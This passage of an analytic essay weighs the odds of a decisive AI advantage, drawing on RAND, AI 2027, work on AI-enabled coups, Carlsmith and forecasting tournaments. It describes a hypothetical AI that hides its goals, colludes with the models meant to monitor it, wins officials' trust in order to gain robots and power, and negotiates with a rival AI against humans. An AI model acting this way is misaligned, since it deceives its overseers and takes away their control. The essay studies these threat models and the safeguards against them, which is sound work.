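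In every scenario, the AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved
- the ability to persuade or deceive people while hiding what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, though not impossible, for an AI to cause human extinction, and that it wouldn't happen by accident. An AI that lacked any one of the four requirements would fail.

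The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that warns about such dangers, answered with *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. Its main objection is that an AI could take control without killing nearly everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 7,800 of the country's inhabitants. An AI that had gained control could kill the rest later, by any method and at any pace.

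This objection is right to distinguish domination from extinction. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could bomb more cities, so the force behind the threat was much greater than the number of deaths suggests. An AI would need a comparable force. The Observatory also objects that a superintelligence wouldn't limit itself to three methods RAND had thought of. A commenter replied that the Observatory should then describe at least one other. Three scenarios can't establish an upper limit on the danger, but suggesting that there is a fourth, without specifying it, doesn't show that the danger is greater.

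RAND's last requirement matters for domination as well as extinction. RAND expects that if a disease killed most of the workforce, "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on for functionality would almost certainly shut down", so an AI that attacked too early would lose its own power supply.

### How many people an AI needs

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes a self-sufficient population of AIs as the milestone for the end of AI's dependence on people. Such a population could survive and keep growing without human work. The AIs would have to run and repair mines, chip factories and power stations. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems going takes tens of millions of people.

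In their debate, Cotra says AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within 10 years. Lee gives this less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. They disagree partly about robots. Cotra suspects the main reason humanoid robots aren't useful yet is that the AI controlling them isn't good enough. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also a problem, especially the hands, and that the robots break down too often.

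The number of robots an AI could keep working depends heavily on how long they last. If factories produce a million robots a month and each lasts ten years, the number in use eventually reaches 120 million. If each lasts a week, the same factories can keep at most about 230,000 working. An AI could compensate with robots that repair other robots, but then much of its workforce would be doing repairs.

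Lee also doubts that AI would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because the workers know countless things that nobody wrote down. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this work, and that a sufficiently capable system could learn by trial and error, as people do. This reply is weaker for the thousands of obscure suppliers that chip factories depend on, because there is less money at stake there than in the factories themselves.

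People could still do useful work when they are no longer in charge. *The industrial explosion* predicts that AI will direct human manual workers before fully automated robot factories exist, because this requires no advance in robotics. Cotra and Lee discuss an extreme version in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what an AI tells them. Lee thinks this would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace those workers, though he hopes people would refuse.

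The number of people the AI still needs is therefore a better guide to whether it could take over than the date when it needs nobody. Suppose it needs 30 million people today and automation removes 99 percent of their work. The remaining 300,000 could still stop it by going on strike, if they knew what was happening and could agree to act. Cotra points out that if the number fell to a few hundred, the AI would need only a small group of willing or coerced helpers.

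Companies will reduce this number for ordinary commercial reasons, so an AI can become less dependent without doing anything suspicious. Lee expects them to automate 95 to 99 percent of many jobs and keep a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. But companies may lose control of the robots they build. RAND warns that millions of robots in ordinary use could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. An AI that took them over would not have to spend years manufacturing its own, though owners who kept a way to disconnect the robots by hand could limit the damage.

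### Waiting to be given control

If attacking early is so dangerous, an AI might wait until people had built the machines it needed. The best-known story of this kind is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. In one of its two endings, an American company called OpenBrain relies on Agent-5, an AI that secretly has its own goals. Several hundred thousand copies of Agent-5 share a memory. Weaker models are supposed to monitor it, but some are obsolete, one is colluding with it, and Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system.

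In the AI 2027 scenario, an AI called Agent-5 could try a coup in late 2027, but people could probably still shut it down. It therefore makes itself useful to officials and lobbies for more authority. The United States repeatedly grants this authority, partly because a Chinese project is only months behind. By the end of 2028, factories under AI management are making a million robots a month. The AI's successor kills humanity in 2030, when robots no longer need people to maintain them.

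The AI Futures Project explains this patience by arguing that an AI that wants to use the resources of space for billions of years loses almost nothing by starting a few years late, but could lose everything in a failed coup. Such an AI gains far more by raising its chance of success from 60 to 95 percent than by acting two years earlier. An AI that expected its makers to replace it next month could not wait that long.

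AI 2027 says its scenario doesn't rely on supernatural persuasion and would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. The scenario also offers an answer to Patel's argument that power depends on authority and trust, because people give the AI both.

RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Benjamin Boudreaux, describes how such a handover could happen gradually. Organisations might automate decisions that people now make, or treat AIs as members of decision-making groups. The least visible mechanism is "agenda control", in which people still choose but AI selects the options they see. Suppose a minister must decide ten questions, and a third of the possible policies on each would suit the AI. A minister who considered every policy, without regard to whether it suited the AI, would choose ten that did only about once in 59,000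 attempts. If the AI shows the minister only policies that suit it, all ten choices will suit it, even though the minister chooses freely among the options shown.

If an AI's route to power depends on people's consent, they have many chances to withdraw it. In the story's other ending, OpenBrain's oversight committee votes 6 to 4 to slow down. Its researchers cut the AI's copies off from their shared memory, question them separately and catch them in contradictory lies. The company then shuts the AI down and builds a more transparent one. Together, the two endings make a good case that an AI could win without a war, but also that it could lose if people investigated early enough. A story can't show which outcome is more likely, because that depends on how people would behave.

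Events have not followed the dates in AI 2027 exactly, and AI 2027 never presented them as certain. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been its authors' single most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A delay of a year or two would change little in the argument, because it depends more on the order of events. The AI has to gain officials' trust before they can check its goals, and it has to get robots before they stop trusting it.

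### Seizing a state with loyal AI

A small group that already holds office can skip most of this waiting. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider how a head of state, a general or the leaders of an AI company could use AI to seize power in their own country.

Ordinary coups need many accomplices. In August 1991, the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB joined a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1 percent chance of refusing or reporting it, the chance that none does is about 0.004 percent, compared with 82 percent for a plot that needs 20.

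AI that can do the work of soldiers, officials and analysts removes the need for most of them. Copies of one model will also tend to behave alike, so if there is a 30 percent chance that the model refuses to help with a coup, the plot has a 70 percent chance of getting its help whether it needs a hundred copies or a hundred thousand. If the plot also needs 20 human accomplices, the chance that everyone cooperates is 57 percent. Patel's objection that power requires cooperation still holds for the population as a whole, but a ruler with automated police would need much less cooperation.

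Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three main dangers. A leader might have AI systems built to be openly loyal to him or her, and justify this as ordinary military discipline. Someone with access to training might give a model a secret loyalty, which could persist in every system the model later helped to build. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

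Each danger calls for a different safeguard. Developers can train AI to obey the law rather than any one person and to refuse to help with a seizure of power. This works only if the plotters can't retrain the model, so changes to important systems should require approval from several people who answer to different institutions. Independent auditors can look for secret loyalties, but they need access to the training records as well as the finished model, because a well-hidden loyalty might appear only when a particular person gives an order. Giving legislatures, courts and opposition parties equally good AI would help them notice and respond to a plot.

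Governments can also delay giving AI control of weapons, or keep enough human soldiers to stop the machines. Without automated force, a president's AI can draft orders and plan arrests, but people still have to carry them out. This safeguard is simple, but a military race would put governments under great pressure to abandon it. In *AI 2027*, American commanders accept automated weapons because Agent-5 warns them about Chinese ones, while the Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing.

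A coup also gives the plotters control of only one country. If that country was one of several with good AI and nuclear weapons, its new rulers would still face the military and economic obstacles that any state faces. A coup leads to world domination only if the country was already close to it, or if the coup removes something that was holding the country back, such as voters who oppose a war.

Human plotters might not stay in charge either. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that they would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could no longer easily use other people to control it. If the AI had its own goals, the plotters would have done the hardest part of its work by removing everyone who might have stopped it. If it handed them power as instructed, that would be some evidence that its makers had made it obedient, but the plotters would still have power over everyone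 else.

### Whether several AIs would check one another

Barak and Edelman hope that people with their own AI could resist a hostile one, and this applies to all of these routes. An AI that secretly bought laboratories, took over robots or misrepresented a minister's options would have to deceive other companies' AI systems as well as people. If three monitors each have an independent 70 percent chance of noticing a plot, the chance that at least one does is about 97 percent.

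This protection disappears if the monitors help to hide the plot. They might do so because they are copies of the same model, or because they have different goals but would gain from a deal. *AI 2027* describes the second case. The Chinese AI realises what Agent-5 is doing, since it would do the same, and the two agree to support each other against humans. They later persuade both governments to replace them with a jointly designed successor that supposedly serves both countries but actually serves the two AIs.

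Suppose two AIs would each get 50 units of resources from a successful joint takeover and nothing from a failed one. Either could instead report the other and receive a guaranteed 10 units from humans. An AI that values only resources should join the plot if its chance of success is above 20 percent. If people could credibly promise 25 units for reporting, the chance would have to be above 50 percent. People can therefore break up an alliance by improving security, which lowers the plot's chance of success, or by offering larger rewards for reporting. An AI that sincerely valued honesty would report the plot regardless of the payoffs.

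The two AIs also have reason not to fight after winning. If they were evenly matched and a war destroyed a fifth of their 100 units of resources, each would expect 40 units, less than the 50 it would get by sharing. But each has to trust the other to keep its promise. The jointly designed successor is meant to solve this problem. As the AIs replace themselves with it, a growing share of each side's machines obeys the agreement, so a side that broke its word when the replacement was 30 percent complete would have to fight 30 percent of its own infrastructure.

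That solution requires the AIs to know how to give a successor exactly the goals they have agreed on, the problem their human makers failed to solve. They would also have to negotiate the agreement without being noticed. Developers can make this harder by using monitors with different origins, blocking private communication between them, and questioning each one separately.

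## Combining the steps into a probability

A disarming strike, a runaway economy and a secret takeover could each fail in many ways, but an actor that wants to dominate the world needs only one of them to work. The scenario also needs a lasting lead and skill that turns into power, so its probability is the product of three numbers:

P(decisive advantage) = P(lead) × P(conversion, given the lead) × P(at least one route works, given both)

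These numbers are meaningful only if the forecaster specifies the actor, the threshold and the date. The date alone can change the answer greatly. If somebody has a 1 percent chance of gaining a decisive advantage each year, the chance is about 10 percent over ten years and 39 percent over fifty.

### A sceptic and a proponent

The table gives invented figures for a proponent and a sceptic who agree on the actor, threshold and date. The last column shows the sceptic's total if the sceptic adopts the proponent's figure for that row's condition only.

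| Condition | Sceptic | Proponent | Sceptic's total after conceding this condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large lead arises and lasts | 0.3 | 0.8 | 4.8% |
| Skill converts into power | 0.3 | 0.8 | 4.8% |
| At least one route works | 0.2 | 0.7 | 6.3% |
| All three | 1.8% | 44.8% | |

The two totals differ by a factor of 25. The routes contribute most to the difference. Adopting the higher estimate for them would multiply the sceptic's total by 3.5, compared with about 2.7 for either of the other conditions. No single input explains the whole disagreement, since even a sceptic who became certain that some route would work would reach a total of only 9 percent.

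Sceptics can easily count the same obstacle twice. Suppose a sceptic assigns conversion a probability of only 0.3 because rivals would resist, and then assigns the routes only 0.2 for the same reason. If the sceptic has already accounted for most of the resistance in the first figure, the second should be higher. Raising the second figure to 0.6 would triple the total to 5.4 percent.

### How much several routes add

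If three routes each have a 20 percent chance of working and are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. If they either all work or all fail, the chance is 20 percent.

The truth is probably in between, because a very large lead would help with every route. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the leader is so far ahead that each route has an 80 percent chance of working, and otherwise each route has a 5 percent chance. Each route still has a 20 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is 31 percent.

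| Relation between the three routes | Chance that at least one works | Total with the proponent's other two figures |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 49% | 31% |
| Partly dependent on the same large lead | 31% | 20% |
| Stand or fall together | 20% | 13% |

One route can also close another. A country whose disarming strike fails will probably not get the chance to outgrow its rivals peacefully.

Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) describes four alternative ways AI could gain a decisive advantage. Three are sudden: the right software might arrive when the world already has far more computing power than the software needs, AIs might design ever faster computers to run on, or they might make themselves more intelligent. In the fourth, AI gradually takes over more of the economy, and people hand it more control. These paths can also combine, since an AI that had slowly gained power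 could later find a way to make itself much stronger.

Sotala's later book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019), adds alternatives at other points, such as how an AI escapes its makers' control and how many AIs are involved. Because there are several paths, blocking one is not enough to dismiss the danger. Sotala also argues that some of the crucial abilities could emerge well before superintelligence.

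But Sotala's list supports a high probability of catastrophe better than a high probability of domination. Many of the paths lead only to what Sotala calls a major strategic advantage, which is enough to cause a catastrophe. Sotala also notes that an AI that turned on its makers might want only more autonomy and protection from stronger AIs. If ten paths lead to disaster and two of them end in world domination, an estimate of the probability of decisive advantage should count only those two. The paths also share requirements, such as an AI whose aims conflict with people's, so they are far from independent.

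### Splitting an argument into too many steps

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump needed to get through and given each a 50 percent chance. Trump won the nomination. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky uses this forecast to show how multiplying the probabilities of many stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

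One surprise proves little, since events with a 2 percent chance do sometimes happen. The better evidence is that after Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave 74 percent. Getting that far had shown that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed, and so more likely to pass the remaining stages too.

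Yudkowsky identifies three errors. When people estimate the probability of a later stage, they forget to assume that the earlier stages have succeeded. They treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. They also avoid assigning probabilities near 0 or 100 percent, so every extra stage lowers the final probability, which tempts a motivated sceptic to add more.

The first error can be very large. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of six steps has a 90 percent chance in a fast world and a 10 percent chance in a slow one. Each step then has a 50 percent chance overall, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6 percent. But if the first step happens, the world is probably fast, so the second step now has an 82 percent chance, the third 89 percent, and the rest about 90 percent. Multiplying the first step's 50 percent by these conditional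 figures gives the correct answer, 27 percent.

A sceptic can guard against this error by imagining that the earlier conditions already hold. Someone who gives conversion a 0.3 chance should imagine that one country's AI is 20 years ahead, that its rivals have failed to steal it, and that nobody has sabotaged it, and then consider whether 0.3 still seems right. Grace does something similar in reverse. After each gap in the argument for AI risk, she describes how the world might look if the gap mattered.

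Multiplying the probabilities of steps isn't a mistake in itself. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, and recalled that its best forecasters did this all the time. Another complained that calling the method a fallacy lets critics dismiss an analysis without finding an error in it.

The opposite error is to list many routes and slightly overestimate each. Suppose there are ten mutually exclusive routes, each with a true probability of 2 percent. If a forecaster gives each 5 percent, the total rises from 20 to 50 percent, although no single guess looks unreasonable. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that people rarely do this sum openly. They remark that something could happen in many ways and leave the impression that it is likely.

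In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2022) says that most possible outcomes of building AGI are ruinous and puts the probability of ruin above 90 percent. On this view, survival, rather than ruin, requires many things to go right. If it requires three independent safeguards, each with an 80 percent chance of working, the chance of survival is only 51 percent. Estimating the probability of both an outcome and its opposite helps show how much the framing matters, but it doesn't show which list of requirements is correct.

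### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known step-by-step estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It covers events up to 2070 and considers systems that are better than the best humans at some powerful kind of work, make plans, and understand what power would do for them. In 2023, superforecasters answered the same questions for the company Good Judgment, and Carlsmith published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Each figure in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

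| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
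| The loss is an existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Low and high guesses for the premises had produced overall estimates from about 1 to 40 percent, so the revision is small compared with the uncertainty. A version with three premises also gave about 5 percent, though Carlsmith admits to already being used to thinking in terms of six.

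The superforecasters were more pessimistic about the first three premises, which multiply to 42 percent for them and 21 percent for Carlsmith. But given those premises, Carlsmith's figures imply a 25 percent chance of catastrophe and the superforecasters' only 0.5 percent. Even without the last premise, which Carlsmith notes is largely about ethics, the premises multiply to 5.4 percent for Carlsmith and 0.5 percent for the superforecasters. Most of that gap comes from the fifth premise, about whether AI would defeat people's attempts to stop it.

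Carlsmith gives that premise a 40 percent probability, conditional on the earlier ones, after weighing two points. A trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and very far from the end of human power. But if AI has done that much damage by seeking power, people have already ignored warnings and failed to prevent it. The superforecasters' 5 percent has some support from Covid-19, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion without destroying its institutions. That comparison is limited, however, because a virus doesn't try to defeat the people fighting it.

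Multiplying the superforecasters' median answers gives 0.2 percent, but when they estimated the whole argument directly, their median was 1 percent. The difference might reflect the error Yudkowsky describes, though a product of medians need not equal the median of the products. Daniel Kokotajlo, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave six probabilities that multiply to 44 percent, but his overall estimate was 65 percent. A forecaster who finds a gap like this should look for a step whose probability is too low or a path the steps leave out.

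Carlsmith's estimate is often quoted in arguments about a decisive advantage, but it measures the chance that humanity loses power to AI, which could happen with many competing AIs, none of which dominates the others. It also excludes cases where people use obedient AI to dominate everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another reviewer, gave the whole argument a probability of 0.5 percent, and later predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the leading state could gain overwhelming military power. These views are compatible because the 0.5 percent applies to AI that nobody controls, while the later prediction is about AI under a government's control.

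### Forecasts of capability, catastrophe and control

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists from June to October 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives the separate figures for AI.

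*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a smaller follow-up in 2023 by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, compared 11 specialists who were worried about AI with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of specialists and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey about AGI that closed in May.

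| Study | Event | Specialists | Superforecasters (mostly, in 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 2% |
| 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.4% |
| 2023 | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| 2023 | AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
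| 2023 | AI displaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| 2026 | Most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 80% | 80% |
| 2026 | Year of that agreement, if it happens | 2050 | 2047 |

The 2023 study shows most clearly why forecasts of capability are a poor substitute for forecasts of control. Both groups gave very capable AI about a 90 percent chance by 2100, but their median dates for AI displacing humans were 405 years apart. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to displace humans, or that many tasks would still require people. The displacement forecasts also don't measure the chance of a single winner, and some participants might have welcomed displacement.

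The 2026 panel's demanding definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Meeting this definition would not necessarily give anyone a lead, since five companies could reach it in the same month. The 2050 date assumes that most panelists eventually agree that AGI exists. That has only an 80 percent chance, so the date implies roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050.

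The next survey, in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked about disasters. The median specialist gives a 2 percent chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10 percent of people within a five-year period before 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and a 10 percent chance if it progresses rapidly. These figures don't measure the chance of a decisive advantage, because a war between two evenly matched countries could cause such a catastrophe and a bloodless takeover would not count as one. Specialists also saw a roughly 25 percent chance that rapid progress would leave two more of the world's ten largest economies under authoritarian rule by 2040. This is closer to a forecast about power, but it covers only power within countries.

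These figures can help with parts of the calculation, such as how soon AI might take over research, but none of them is the probability that one state, company or AI will gain a decisive advantage. Estimating that probability also requires estimates of the lead and the routes to that advantage.

Even the forecasts of capability need updating. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median specialist gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Problem by 2040. Claude and Levent Alpoge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. In the 2026 survey, both groups expected the longest task that AI completes 80 percent of the time to reach about three and a half hours by December. METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

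### Why debate moved so few people

The tournament offered money to people who persuaded others, but after four months few participants had changed their minds. Some blame the format. One saw barely any arguing in their group, and others found it slow and tiring to exchange written comments with anonymous teammates. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

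The 2023 study makes this explanation less convincing. Its participants had eight weeks and could talk by video. Those worried about AI typically spent 31 hours on the project, and the sceptics spent 80. Both groups learned to summarise each other's arguments well. Yet the worried group's median estimate of existential catastrophe fell only from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Half of the worried participants who lowered their estimates cited news rather than an argument, saying that public and official attention to AI risk had grown after GPT-4.

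Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to general views of how the world works. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived. Both groups thought it would matter whether evaluators found by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between them.

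*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers a less flattering explanation, that people may look for evidence that confirms their views when they can't be proved wrong for decades. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were.

That is some reason to doubt the specialists, but the superforecasters did worse on the early questions about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and specialists 24.6 percent. An AI performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters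 had given a 2.3 percent chance. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had no clear relation to how worried a person was about long-term risks.

The track record therefore doesn't show which group to believe, and averaging their estimates doesn't help much, because the result depends on the kind of average. The ordinary average of 20 percent and 0.12 percent is about 10 percent, while the geometric mean is 1.5 percent. The wording of a question can change the result even more. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold. Specialists and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to wording, but nobody tested this in the tournament.

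### What war games can show

Another approach is to run strategic exercises, which put people in the position of rival leaders to see what they do. In *Intelligence Rising*, players represent governments and technology companies and decide how to develop and use AI, while facilitators work out the consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years and concludes that races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe. The AI Futures Project also ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*.

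Such games are useful for finding decisions that planners have overlooked. If officials who play the American side repeatedly hide an accident from their allies, real officials might do so too. But the players know it is a game and that nobody will be harmed. The *Intelligence Rising* findings also rest on what facilitators noticed, rather than an experiment that compared different rules.

A game's rules can determine who dominates before anyone plays. Suppose one team starts with 12 points of AI capability and another with 10. A team wins outright when it has three times as much as its rival. If the rules let the leader grow by 50 percent a turn and the follower by 20 percent, the leader has 3.7 times as much after five turns and wins. If copying lets the follower grow by 45 percent, the ratio after five turns is only 1.4, too low for the leader to win. If the first version were played 43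 times, the leader would win all 43, but this would provide no evidence about how fast real rivals can copy. RAND's economic simulations have the same limitation, because their results depend on the ranges Sytsma chose.

A better exercise would use several sets of rules, including some written by sceptics, and give followers realistic ways to steal, hide and sabotage. If leaders still won under nearly all of them, designers on both sides of the debate would learn something. But the share of games that end in domination would still not be the probability of domination in the real world, because nobody knows how likely each set of rules is to be right.

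### A checklist for new claims

Anyone who reads that an AI lead will be decisive can test the claim with these questions:

- Who is supposed to win, against whom, by what date, and would they dominate the world or achieve something smaller?
- How long is the lead in calendar time, what pace of research turns it into years of progress, and what could rivals copy, steal or sabotage meanwhile?
- Does the evidence come from tasks with a clear answer, or from success against people who resisted and had comparable AI?
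- What does the plan need besides intelligence, and who controls those things now?
- Which route would the actor take, and what happens if it is 95 or 99 percent successful instead of completely successful?
- Does each probability assume that the earlier steps have happened, and does it count each obstacle only once?
- If there are several routes, what could make them all fail together?
- If the claim relies on a survey, model or war game, what exactly did it measure, and which assumption would reverse the result?
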